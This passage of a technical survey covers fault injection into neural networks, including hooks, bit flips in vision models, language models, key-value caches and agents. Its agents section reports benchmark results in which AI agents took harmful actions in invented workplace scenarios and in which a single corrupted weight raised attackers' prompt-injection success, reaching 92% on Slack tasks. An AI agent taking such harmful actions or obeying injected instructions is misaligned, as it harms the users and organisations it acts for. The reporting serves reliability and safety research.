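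They then simulated more than two million register faults for each of three networks. All four versions of the accelerator exceeded their failure-rate limits. The rates varied with the number of multiply-accumulate units, because that number affects how the chip divides the work and reuses values. On every version, however, the small image classifier CifarNet had the lowest rate and the speech recogniser Wav2Letter had the highest.

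### PyTorchFI's comparisons

Mahmoud and colleagues published one of the first comparisons using forward hooks in 2020. They tested six ImageNet classifiers with eight-bit activations: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet and VGG19. In each run they flipped one random bit in one random activation. They used only images that the model classified correctly without a fault, and counted a failure if the top class changed. A little under 1% of the more than 107 million injections caused a failure.

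AlexNet and ShuffleNet were about equally susceptible, although AlexNet is much less accurate. The researchers suggest that susceptibility depends partly on how a network connects its layers. However, they measured failures per fault, not per image. Standard versions of ShuffleNet produce several times as many activations as AlexNet, so if every activation were equally likely to be faulty, ShuffleNet would fail several times as often per image.

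The experiment held the error model, format and outcome measure constant, but each network had its own set of correctly classified images. The paper gives margins of error below 0.2 percentage points at 99% confidence, which is wide for rates under 1%. If the injections were independent and evenly divided among the networks, the margins would be only about 0.006 points.

Object detectors need a different outcome measure because they have no single top answer. A fault can make a detector miss an object, misplace its outline, mislabel it or report an object that isn't there. Mahmoud and colleagues produced phantom objects in YOLOv3 using a single photograph, so their result doesn't provide a failure rate to compare with the classifiers' 1%.

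In another experiment, the group tested whether training a model against adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to an image that cause a wrong answer) also protects it from hardware faults. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using *interval bound propagation*. For each image, this method calculates how far the class scores could move if each input value changed by up to ε, then trains the network to give the right answer even in the worst case.

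The group tried four values of ε and three weightings of the worst case. Resilience improved overall, most in the first two layers, where the failure rate fell by a factor of up to four. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 3%. Training ResNet18 with injected faults prevented 27% of failures and lowered accuracy by 0.16 points. The two results are hard to compare because the factor of four is the best result from several settings and covers only two layers. Within each experiment, though, the protected and ordinary models have the same architecture and number of activations, so a lower failure rate per fault also means fewer failures per inference.

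### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, a step called *patch embedding*. Its attention layers then combine information from all the patches, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring pixels. Researchers disagree about whether vision transformers or convolutional networks tolerate faults better.

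Tonetto and colleagues compared two transformers, DeiT-T and DeiT-S, with eight convolutional networks, all using eight-bit integers, and counted how often faults changed the top class. When they injected faults into software variables, the top class changed in 9% to 10% of trials for the transformers, and in between 0.60% (ResNeXt32) and 2.67% (MobileNetV2) of trials for the convolutional networks. The gap mostly disappeared in the same group's hardware-level simulation.

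In the convolutional networks, the researchers targeted convolutions. In the transformers, they targeted matrix multiplications in the attention blocks and also the final classification layer, where an error directly changes a class score. Including that layer probably raised the transformers' rates somewhat, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the layer received at most 4% of the faults. Each transformer has at least two such multiplications in each of its 12 blocks, and every targeted layer received the same number of faults.

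These rates are again per fault. ResNeXt32 was the most resilient network in the software test, but it needs about 55 times as many multiplications per image as MobileNetV2. If faults increase in proportion to the arithmetic, ResNeXt32 would fail about 12 times as often per image as MobileNetV2.

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared four vision transformers with ResNet18 and ResNet50, also in eight-bit form, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They flipped bits in the results of individual multiplications and additions at a set bit error rate, rather than corrupting finished layer outputs. ResNet18 began to lose accuracy at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the transformers Swin-T and CaiT-XXS-24. The transformers' accuracy also generally fell more gradually.

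The number of simultaneous faults may explain part of the disagreement. Even if each result has only eight bits, the rates at which accuracy began to fall correspond to roughly nine flips per image in ResNet18 and 65 in Swin-T. Most of these flips each changed one small term in a long sum. Tonetto and colleagues injected one fault at a time, and their software faults bypassed the masking that happens inside the hardware. A transformer could plausibly tolerate many small errors in its sums but still be sensitive to a single large error in a layer's output. Neither study tested both kinds of fault, so they don't establish that either architecture is more resilient in general.

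Xue and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model regained when they protected only one part of it. In the transformers, protecting the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately, helped most. Protecting attention helped much less, although attention involves a lot of arithmetic. The researchers attribute this to softmax, a function in the attention step that keeps its outputs between 0 and 1, which limits the size of an error.

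### Large and small transformers

*Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* (2025) flipped bits in the eight-bit weights of several versions of the original vision transformer, ViT. The bit error rate that the model could tolerate varied by several orders of magnitude between versions. Larger models with smaller patches tended to be more robust, even though the large models have about 3.5 times as many weights as the base models and so received proportionally more flips at the same error rate.

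The first transformer layer was especially sensitive. To find out why, the researchers removed one layer at a time by replacing it with a function that returns its input unchanged. The resulting accuracy losses followed a pattern similar to that from bit flips. Faults therefore seem to do the most damage in layers that contribute most to the answer.

Beam tests gave a different result for model size. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (2025), Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues exposed a small Google accelerator to neutrons while it ran six vision transformers. A beam test measures failures over time, so its results reflect both how often faults occur and what effects they have. ViT-16 produced silent errors at 5.31 times the rate of the smaller ViT-8. Most of these errors changed the class probabilities but not the top class.

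ViT-16 has twice as many attention heads (units that each compare the image patches differently) as ViT-8, and each head is twice as wide. It also uses larger patches. To separate these effects, Coelho and colleagues irradiated parts of the models separately. Doubling the width of a single head made little difference, but a block with 16 wide heads had 2.51 times the error rate of a block with eight narrow ones. They concluded that the number of heads matters more than their width.

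*Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis* and the beam test can both be right, because a large model may tolerate a higher error rate in its stored weights and still produce more errors on a real chip, where it uses more circuits and buffers. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models*, which combined beam tests and software simulation of 12 vision transformers on Nvidia GPUs, also links larger models to a higher expected error rate.

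CCT, a transformer that uses convolutions to create its patches, had the lowest error rate in the Coral test. ViT-8, which has the same number of heads, had 1.71 times CCT's error rate. Overlapping convolutions store some of each patch's information in its neighbours, which may help the model recover when one patch is wrong.

Coelho and colleagues then used a method similar to a forward hook. They recorded the wrong outputs that individual parts of the model produced in the beam, inserted them at the matching point in the full model, and checked the final answer. Transformer layers had the most errors, but these rarely changed the answer. Errors in the patch embedding changed it in about 15% of cases for ViT-8 and 20% for ViT-16. Since this step needs little arithmetic and runs only once per image, a designer could run it twice and compare the results with little extra computation.

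### Networks made of lookup tables

The largest differences in resilience appear between small models with very different designs. Bacellar and colleagues compared ordinary networks with *lookup-table networks*, which have no weights. Each unit in a lookup-table network reads a few binary inputs as an address and returns the bit stored there. A table with six inputs has 64 entries, so flipping one entry changes the unit's output for only one of the 64 input patterns. In an ordinary network, flipping a bit in a weight changes the unit's sum whenever that weight's input is not zero.

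The tests covered handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, spoken keywords and machine sounds. The researchers flipped bits in the stored weights or tables at a range of bit error rates, with about 100 trials for each. FP32 and FP16 networks collapsed at around 10⁻⁵, while networks with one-bit weights remained usable up to about 10⁻³. The lookup-table networks lost about 2% accuracy with 10% of their bits flipped and 8% with 20% flipped. Standard small convolutional networks in floating point did no better than chance with 1% of their bits flipped.

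Differences in size can't explain a gap this large, since even a very small network receives many flips at such rates. Size complicates the comparison more in another of the study's tests, which varied the width of an ordinary FP32 network. On handwritten digits, a network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% accuracy at a rate of 10⁻⁵, while one with 64 units was barely affected. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to errors adding up across a wide layer.

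But the wide network also has 16 times as many weights, so it receives about 260 flips per trial, of which eight hit a top exponent bit. The narrow network receives about 16 flips, and a top exponent bit flips in fewer than half of its trials. The wide network would probably do worse even if both were equally resilient per fault. The test of sparse networks avoids this problem by comparing models of equal size in memory, and it found that networks with at least 90% of their connections removed consistently outperformed dense ones.

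When every stored bit flips, lookup-table networks with an even number of layers partly recover. The first layer outputs the opposite of each correct bit, so the second layer reads the opposite address in a table that is also inverted. Trained tables often hold opposite values at opposite addresses, so the two inversions tend to cancel out.

Bacellar and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace large convolutional networks or transformers. Their experiments corrupted only stored weights and tables, not activations. In a lookup-table network, an activation is a single bit, and flipping it makes the next table return the entry at a different address. Measuring how often that changes the final answer would require a separate fault injection campaign with hooks on the layer outputs.

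## What does the method show about language models and agents?

An image classifier runs each layer once per image. A language model runs the same layers again for every token it generates, using its earlier tokens as input. An experimenter therefore has to choose when a fault occurs as well as where, because one wrong token near the start can change all the tokens after it.

### Many passes for one answer

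When a language model answers a 500-token prompt with 200 tokens, it first processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called *prefill*. Each layer's output then has 500 rows, one per token. The model uses the last row to score every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score becomes the *first token* of the answer. In the *decoding* stage, the model takes the token it has just written as input, produces the next one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Each decoding pass produces only one row per layer. A hook on a layer therefore runs once during prefill and 199 times during decoding.

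The attention step calculates three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. The model compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens to decide how much of each earlier value to use. Those keys and values don't change, so the model stores them in the *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them. If a fault during prefill corrupts a key, every later pass reads the wrong number from the cache, even though the hook injected the fault only once.

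The hook below flips one bit in one chosen pass of a 16-bit model.

```python
target = 5                       # 0 = prompt, 1 = first decoding pass, ...
calls = 0                        # set back to 0 before each new prompt

def flip_once(module, inputs, output):
    global calls
    step, calls = calls, calls + 1
    if step != target:
        return None              # leave this pass unchanged
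    corrupted = output.clone()
    bits = corrupted.view(torch.int16)
    bits[0, -1, 100] ^= 1 << 14  # answer 0, last row, activation 100
    return corrupted
```

### LLMFI and GoldenTransformer

Huang and colleagues built LLMFI to control this timing. Its injector uses forward hooks on activations to imitate faults in arithmetic circuits, and pre-hooks on weights to imitate faults in memory. Its inspector finds the target layer by matching the layer's name against a pattern, because developers divide their models into layers differently. For example, Microsoft's Phi computes queries, keys and values in one layer, while DeepSeek's model uses three.

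A scheduler then picks the stage. The prefill pass normally produces the first token, but LLMFI fills the cache with one pass over the prompt and then produces the first token with a second pass over only the last prompt token. In a reimplementation, the first pass should exclude the last prompt token, or the cache will contain it twice.

LLMFI always uses greedy decoding. The extra pass and the hook's checks add 10 to 15% to the running time. A question from ARC, a set of school science questions, took Phi about 780 to 840 milliseconds without LLMFI and 870 to 920 with it.

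The study covered three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Google's Gemma 7B) and 13 tasks. Nine tasks were multiple choice, and the other four required mathematical solutions or computer programs. Each trial flipped one bit at a random place in an FP16 model, and the researchers made ten injections per question for each stage and type of fault. The study took about 3,000 GPU-hours.

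*GoldenTransformer* offers a wider range of faults but less control over timing. Besides flipping bits, it can add noise, limit or erase activations, switch off parts of the attention step, and corrupt the mask that determines which tokens the model may read. Users choose a fault's type, layer and severity, but the paper describes no setting for the decoding step at which the fault occurs. The tool restores the weights afterwards.

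The two experiments on language models are small demonstrations. In the first, adding noise to the weights of any of the ten layers tested lowered DistilBERT's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive. Each trial used only 50 reviews, so one review changed the accuracy by two percentage points. The standard DistilBERT has only six transformer layers, so it is unclear what the ten layers were. In the second, flipping fraction bits in GPT-2 had a statistically significant effect in one layer out of ten. With ten independent tests at 95% confidence, harmless faults would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time.

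### Stages and tasks

The table gives the three models' average percentage accuracy on four of the tasks in LLMFI's tests. The first number in each pair is for activation faults and the second is for weight faults.

| Task | Clean run | Prefill | First token | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (multiple choice) | 76.31 | 75.73 / 74.93 | 73.41 / 75.82 | 76.22 / 76.31 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 83.71 | 82.81 / 82.05 | 79.47 / 83.12 | 83.71 / 83.71 |
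| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 61.22 | 60.39 / 59.29 | 59.97 / 59.02 | 60.47 / 60.23 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.43 | 40.18 / 38.23 | 38.48 / 37.43 | 41.99 / 41.85 |

The largest average losses were about 4 points in multiple choice, on BoolQ, and 5 points in generation, on HumanEval. Most bit flips had no effect, but a few did a lot of damage. When a prefill fault hit the top exponent bit of an activation, Phi lost 21 points on BoolQ. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so those hits alone would lower the average by 1.3 points, which matches the measured drop from random flips.

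In multiple choice, the first token is usually the whole answer, so activation faults in the first-token pass were the most harmful and later faults had almost no effect. However, most failures in real use would probably come from prefill. With a 500-token prompt, prefill does roughly 500 times as much arithmetic as a pass over one token. A prefill fault lowered BoolQ accuracy by 0.9 points and a first-token fault by 4.2, so if faults occur in proportion to the arithmetic, prefill faults would reduce accuracy about 100 times as much in total as first-token faults.

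In the generative tasks, weight faults did more damage than activation faults. A wrong activation directly affects only one pass, while a wrong weight stays wrong for the rest of the answer. Small differences in the table mean little, though, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and a five-point difference is about eight of them.

Faults early in decoding were harder to recover from than later ones, but some tokens also mattered much more than others. For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Phi nearly always solved the problem, but faults at two of these steps lowered its success rate by up to 10%. The researchers suspect that such steps produce tokens that the rest of the calculation depends on, such as numbers.

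Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger campaign, with over 13 million injections, in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*. They used hooks to inject activation faults and overwrote weights directly, always flipping two bits in a weight because ECC would repair one. Scores fell by an average of 2.28% relative to the clean run, with average losses of 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on generative tasks. The largest loss was 13.09%, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with weight faults.

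Sun and colleagues also found weight faults more harmful than activation faults, and traced how each kind spreads. A wrong weight corrupts one column of the layer's output, or one number for every token in the pass, while a wrong activation at first corrupts only one row, which belongs to a single token. They did not test the first-token pass separately, so their result doesn't contradict LLMFI's finding that activation faults are worse in that pass.

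Models were more resilient on GSM8K when they wrote out their reasoning. Activation faults during the reasoning hardly changed the final score, because the models could often correct a wrong step before giving the answer. Sun and colleagues also tried *beam search*, which develops several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. It reduced the damage from activation faults, but the improvement was statistically clear only in models fine-tuned for translation or summarisation. Using just two candidates gave most of the benefit.

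Model size made no clear difference to the damage per fault in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, although the largest model has about 21 times as many weights in which faults can occur as the smallest.

In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied errors in the arithmetic of chips running at low voltage. They flipped bits in the 32-bit sums of eight-bit models at a set error rate. Errors in prefill did more harm than errors in decoding when Meta's LLaMA-2-7B summarised news articles and when it solved arithmetic problems. The researchers attribute this to decoding's heavy reliance on the keys and values cached during prefill. In summarisation, prefill probably also received more errors, because the article is much longer than the summary.

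### Weak layers

A language model is a stack of transformer blocks, 32 in Phi. Each block has an attention step, which ends with the *output projection*, and a feed-forward step, which expands each token's list of numbers and then shortens it with the *down-projection*. Skip connections add the results of both steps to a running list of numbers for the token, which all later blocks use.

Huang and colleagues injected activation faults into one block at a time during the first-token pass. Phi scored between 81.26% and 82.21% on ARC with faults in any of the first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with faults in any of the last three. The gap is small, but accuracy also dropped when faults were in the final three or four blocks of the other two models. They think that later blocks can partly correct an error, and that a fault near the end leaves few blocks to do so.

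Xie and colleagues found the opposite order, with early layers somewhat more vulnerable, but they injected errors throughout prefill. In prefill, a wrong number in the last block's output for an early prompt token has no effect on the answer, because the model uses only the last token's output to choose the first token of the answer. The same error in an early block changes that token's keys and values in all the later blocks. This could explain their result on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, but not their similar result on Wikipedia text, where they scored predictions at every position.

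The studies agree more on which parts within a block are most sensitive to faults. In LLMFI's tests of the final block, the down-projection was the most sensitive layer in all three models. Faults there lowered BoolQ accuracy from 84.00% to 76.78% in Phi, from 82.13% to 72.13% in DeepSeek and from 85.01% to 74.58% in Gemma. Xie and colleagues found the down-projection and the output projection far more sensitive than the other parts in LLaMA-2-7B and the older OPT-1.3B.

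They disagree about the cause. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the number of values a layer outputs: a layer that outputs more values than it receives spreads an error thinly, and one that outputs fewer concentrates it. But the output projection in LLaMA-2-7B and OPT-1.3B doesn't reduce the number of values, and it was still among the most sensitive parts.

Xie and colleagues blame the normalisation that follows both layers. In LLaMA, this step divides each number in a token's list by the list's root-mean-square. Suppose the list has 4,096 numbers of about 1, and a fault turns one of them into 10,000. The root-mean-square rises from 1 to about 156, so normalisation shrinks the correct numbers to less than a hundredth of their proper size. This explanation covers both layers and is the more convincing.

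Sun and colleagues, by contrast, describe normalisation as a barrier to errors. Both descriptions can be right. Normalisation treats each token separately, so it can corrupt the affected token's values while keeping the damage from spreading to other tokens.

Xie and colleagues varied the number of errors while keeping their sum constant. The sensitive layers tolerated the errors only when they were many and small. The other layers also tolerated a few very large errors, and performed worst with a moderate number of medium-sized ones. A ranking of layers based on single bit flips may therefore not hold for a chip that makes frequent small errors.

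Huang and colleagues applied checksums (sums that reveal an error in a matrix multiplication) only to the weak layers, such as the two projections, which shorten the list or keep its length. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering less than a third of the matrix arithmetic. The researchers also generated the first token twice and compared the results, which detected 82% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by 3.4%.

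### Mixture-of-experts models and the cache

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are feed-forward networks, and a *router* in each block picks a few of them for each token. A fault in an expert that the model doesn't use has no effect. Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 41.9 billion parameters, with Phi-3.5-mini, an ordinary (*dense*) model from the same series. Weight faults in prefill lowered the mixture-of-experts model's scores by 0.66 points on ARC and 1.50 on BoolQ, and the dense model's by 1.38 and 2.33. Activation faults had similar effects in both.

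These losses are again per fault. Phi-3.5-MoE has 11 times as many weights as the dense model, so at the same error rate per bit, it would lose roughly five to seven times as much accuracy to weight faults.

Sun and colleagues found mixture-of-experts models more resilient in translation and question answering but slightly less resilient in multiple choice. They suggest that when the model reads the whole prompt in one pass, errors from a faulty expert spread to other tokens and change which experts the later routers select. They tested an unofficial model built from 3-billion-parameter Llama models and flipped two bits per weight, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Neither result is enough to establish which architecture is more resilient in multiple choice.

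Both groups consider the router a weak spot. When Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in a router weight during translation, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials, and the output text changed in 47.4% of those. Translation quality fell by only about 2%. The routers in Phi-3.5-MoE hold less than 0.1% of its parameters, so random faults rarely hit them.

The key-value cache needs a different injection method because it isn't the output of a layer. Huang and colleagues used the code that runs the model to change the stored numbers between passes. Faults in the cache lowered ARC accuracy by 0.23 points in DeepSeek and 0.78 in Phi, less than faults in weights did. Keys and values were about equally sensitive. However, the effect varied greatly between layers. Phi scored 82.50% with faults in layer 8 of the cache but 73.33% with faults in layer 9, and the researchers could not explain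 the difference.

### Changed answers and wrong answers

Huang and colleagues warn that a model's accuracy reveals little about its resilience if the model does badly without faults. Suppose a fault replaces a fraction f of the answers with random picks from k options. If the clean accuracy is a, the accuracy falls by

f × (a − 1/k)

The three models average 84% on BoolQ, which has two answer options, and randomising a tenth of their answers lowers accuracy by 3.4 points. On XCOPA, a two-option test in less common languages, they average 55.7%, and the same fault lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points. The models would look very resilient on XCOPA because they were mostly guessing already.

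The share of answers that change avoids this problem, but many changed answers are still correct. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured both how often answers changed and how often they became wrong after faults in a shared part of the key-value cache. When many requests begin with the same instructions, a server can store the keys and values for those instructions once and reuse them, so one flipped bit affects all of these requests. They flipped the top fraction bit of single bfloat16 values at 30 random places in Qwen3-8B's cache. The table covers only questions that the model answered correctly in the clean run.

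| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with reasoning) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

TriviaQA and MBPP+ had about the same share of harmful faults, but ranking tasks by changed answers would make TriviaQA look by far the safest. This difference is plausible because programmers can write a correct program in many ways, while a different short answer is often wrong. Automatic scoring somewhat overstated the harm on TriviaQA because it rejected some correct answers with unusual wording. When the researchers read the changes themselves, they judged 47% harmful.

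Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without a fault. To find these questions, Yamamoto and Matsuura had the model answer each one 16 times without a fault, choosing tokens with some randomness. On TriviaQA, the model made at least one mistake on 11% of the questions, and every harmful fault occurred on one of these. An experimenter could use this test, which takes little compute, to predict which questions are at risk before injecting any faults.

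Answers can also change without a fault. When the server batched the same requests differently, which slightly alters the rounding, 11% of the MBPP+ answers changed, although none became wrong. On MMLU-Pro, 1.5% of answers became wrong. A campaign should therefore keep the batches identical across runs.

The model's ordinary mistakes can also distort a count of failure types. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the weights of reasoning and coding models at bit error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. At the lowest rates, most bad answers were fluent but contained faulty logic. On competition mathematics, answers at higher rates mixed languages or stopped too early, and finally became meaningless strings of tokens. On programming tasks, answers suddenly became meaningless tokens just above a rate of 10⁻⁹. Huang and colleagues also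 saw DeepSeek sometimes switch from English to Chinese.

A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits. At a rate of 10⁻¹² per bit, 0.11 flips are expected per run, so about nine runs in ten contain no fault. Most of the faulty logic at this rate is therefore probably the model's normal error. At 10⁻⁹, about 110 flips are expected, seven of them in a top exponent bit, which makes the sudden collapse less surprising.

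A similar doubt applies to the finding by Sun and colleagues that most corrupted GSM8K answers were subtly wrong, not visibly garbled. They counted an answer as corrupted if it differed from the correct solution, not from the model's answer without faults, so the faults may not have caused some of the subtle errors. Garbled answers, which are easier to attribute to the faults, made up as much as 13.28% of outputs with weight faults and about 1% with activation faults. Bit flips confined to the fraction bits never caused them.

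### Agents

An agent reads the result of each tool call before deciding what to do next, so it may be able to correct an earlier mistake. Rubey and colleagues tested this in 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, injecting a fault in over 4,300 of the runs. The tasks came from HomeBench, which involves controlling smart-home devices; AgentDojo, in which agents use tools while an attacker tries to mislead them; and Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether a model takes harmful actions in invented workplace scenarios.

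In each faulty run, the researchers flipped two random bits in one random weight and left it corrupted until the run ended. Changing a weight requires no activation hook. Because the corruption lasted the whole run, the results show the effect of a lasting memory error, not a single wrong calculation.

Only AgentDojo gave the agents several turns to recover. The table shows how often two kinds of error occurred in its faulty runs and how often the agent still completed the task.

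| Model | Runs with endless repetition | Recovered | Runs with a malformed tool call | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Some agents checked the result of a malformed call, found that nothing had changed and sent a corrected one. Others compared the call with the tool's description and found the mismatch. No agent recovered from endless repetition, in which the model writes the same token until it reaches its limit. This is partly because the test, AgentDojo, ends a run when a turn contains no valid action.

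The paper doesn't report how often agents made malformed calls in runs without faults, so it is unclear how many of these calls the faults caused. Qwen3.8-27B made a malformed call in 61.4% of its runs with faults, yet it completed 57% of its tasks with faults and 51% without. Random faults are unlikely to improve an agent, and this model may make many malformed calls even without them. The recovery rates therefore show that agents can repair malformed calls, but not necessarily that they can repair the effects of hardware faults.

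Faults also made Qwen3.6-27B write 38% more output tokens on average across the three benchmarks. Runs with endless repetition produced 96% of the extra tokens, and no agent recovered from those in AgentDojo. Most of the increase therefore came from failed output, although Rubey and colleagues attribute it to recovery. A lower token limit or a simple check for repetition could reduce it. On HomeBench, output rose by 51%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens per run, while accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%.

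Some errors were much harder to notice. The agent wrote fluently and made a valid tool call, but the call used a wrong number, changed a payment without justification or sent a message to the wrong recipient. Checking the call's format would not catch any of these errors.

The effects on safety depended on the model. In Agentic Misalignment, the share of runs with harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6-27B, but fell from 5.6% to 3.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 5.6% to 4.5% for Granite. In AgentDojo, the attacker's average success rate changed by less than two points in every model. Rubey and colleagues then took one fault that had let an attack succeed and tested it on all the AgentDojo tasks. The attacker's success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks involving the messaging service Slack, while the agent did its normal work as well as before. Because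 they picked this fault for its effect, the test shows that one corrupted weight can make an agent much less secure, but not how often this happens.

Agents' behavior also varies from run to run even without an injected fault, and the safety figures have no margins of error. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from this normal variation.

*CREATE* examined errors in an agent's calculations instead of its weights. The agent, JARVIS-1, plays Minecraft using a language model with 8 billion parameters to plan subtasks and a smaller controller to pick each action. The planner and controller both tolerated bit error rates up to about 10⁻⁷, but the controller was much more resilient at higher rates. *CREATE* traces the planner's weakness to a few very large activations followed by normalisation. *ReaLM* reports much the same cause, though some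 of the same researchers worked on both papers. Applying a mathematical rotation to the planner's weights spread the large values over many activations and made the planner more resilient.

JARVIS-1 can recover from some failures because it makes a new plan if a subtask takes more than 600 steps. It fails the whole task only after 12,000 steps. Errors therefore made runs longer as well as lowering the success rate. The extra steps can use up the energy saved by lowering the voltage.

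## Which hardware faults can a hook not represent?

Hooks can access only a layer's inputs and outputs. In between, the chip may perform millions of multiplications and additions, and a fault can hit any of them. Hooks cannot access the running sums inside a layer, the addresses where the chip stores its results, or the control circuits that schedule the work. An experimenter can sometimes work out how such a fault would change the layer's output and have a hook write the wrong numbers there, but this requires information about the chip that a PyTorch model does not contain.

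### Unfinished sums

Suppose a chip adds up the products for one activation in FP16. The running sum has reached 0.5, and the remaining products will add 3.5, so the correct result is 4.0. If the sum's top exponent bit flips now, the sum becomes 32,768. FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so rounding removes the remaining 3.5 and the activation stays at 32,768.

A hook can flip the same bit only in the finished 4.0. The stored exponent of 4.0 is 17, or 10001, so its top bit is already 1. Flipping it gives 00001, which changes the value to 2^(1−15), or about 0.00006, whereas the same flip in the hardware produces an enormous number. No single bit flip turns 4.0 into anything larger than 1,024, so flipping a different bit in the hook can't reproduce the hardware error either.

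Larger errors are much more likely to make the final answer wrong. He, Balaprakash and Li (*FIdelity*, 2020) corrupted single outputs in three image classifiers running in FP16. A change of more than 100 in that output led to a wrong final answer in over 45% of cases, compared with less than 4% for smaller changes.

The mismatch remains even when the accumulator is wider than the numbers it adds, as it often is in real hardware. With an FP32 accumulator and an FP16 output, as in the earlier example, flipping the top exponent bit of the running 0.5 makes the output infinite. Flipping the same bit in the finished 4.0 gives 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which rounds to zero in FP16.

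Faults in integer sums are easier to imitate. Flipping a bit worth 1,024 raises or lowers the running sum by 1,024, and later additions leave that difference unchanged unless the sum overflows. Flipping the same bit in the finished sum causes an equally large error, though sometimes with the opposite sign. The experimenter still has to simulate the 32-bit accumulator, as the tool by Vinck and colleagues does.

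### Fused operations

Some intermediate results never become tensors. A plain PyTorch version of attention computes a table of scores that compares each token with the others, applies softmax, and uses the result to weight the values. A programmer who puts these steps into separate modules can attach a hook to each one. But language models often use a *fused kernel*, a single GPU program that performs all three steps on small blocks of tokens and never writes the full table to main memory. Hooks can then change the queries, keys and values that go in and the result that comes out, but not the scores or the softmax output.

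A fused kernel also holds numbers that the plain version doesn't have. FlashAttention, for example, keeps the largest score so far for each token and subtracts it from the scores before computing softmax. If a fault makes this maximum far too large, every later block gets a weight of almost zero. The output then looks normal even though it was computed from only part of the text.

An experimenter can switch to unfused attention to reach the attention scores, but then injects faults into a calculation that the deployed model does not perform. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* by using NVBitFI to flip bits in the registers of a running Nvidia A100. They traced one wrong output to a single flip that changed an intermediate reciprocal from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷.

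### One fault, many wrong outputs

Chips save energy by fetching a number once and using it in several calculations. If the number is wrong, all of those calculations are wrong too.

Many accelerators do this with a *systolic array*, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours. In a common design, each multiplier holds one weight. Inputs travel from left to right along the rows, and running sums travel down the columns, so each column produces one output. Take a three-by-three grid with these weights:

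| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the inputs (1, 2, 3), the first column computes 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 5. The next table shows the outputs for three sets of inputs, with wrong values in bold. The link faults are in the wire that carries the second input from column 1 to column 2, and the weight fault is in the multiplier at the centre. All of these faults affect the bit worth 8.

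| Inputs | Clean run | Link bit flips once | Link bit stuck at 1 | Weight bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 5, 5, 7 | 5, **13**, **15** | 5, **13**, **15** | 5, **21**, 7 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 5 | 2, 1, 5 | 2, **9**, **13** | 2, 1, 5 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 2, 5, 5 | 2, 5, 5 | 2, **13**, **13** | 2, **13**, 5 |

The brief link fault corrupts part of one row of outputs, and the stuck link corrupts two whole columns. The wrong weight corrupts one column, except where the input it multiplies is zero.

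A pre-hook that changes the second input from 2 to 10 does not reproduce the link fault, because it also corrupts the first output, which the hardware computed before the input reached the faulty wire. A forward hook can write the correct values, 13 and 15, in the last two positions, but only if the experimenter knows the layout of the grid and the position of the fault.

Large layers do not fit on the grid, so the chip cuts their matrices into *tiles* and processes them one after another. This limits how far a transient fault can spread. In the earlier ResNet50 example, a wrong weight in PyTorch contributed to 3,136 activations. A fault in a register beside the multipliers, however, affects only the outputs that the chip computes before it loads the next value. *Thales* gives the example of a register whose weight is used four times, so a bit flip there corrupts at most four activations.

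GPUs also produce clusters of errors. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran plain matrix multiplications in their neutron beam and classified the wrong results by shape, as a single element, a line, a rectangle or a random scatter. Most errors involved more than one element, although each came from a single particle. When they injected single bit flips into instruction results, only one element was wrong every time.

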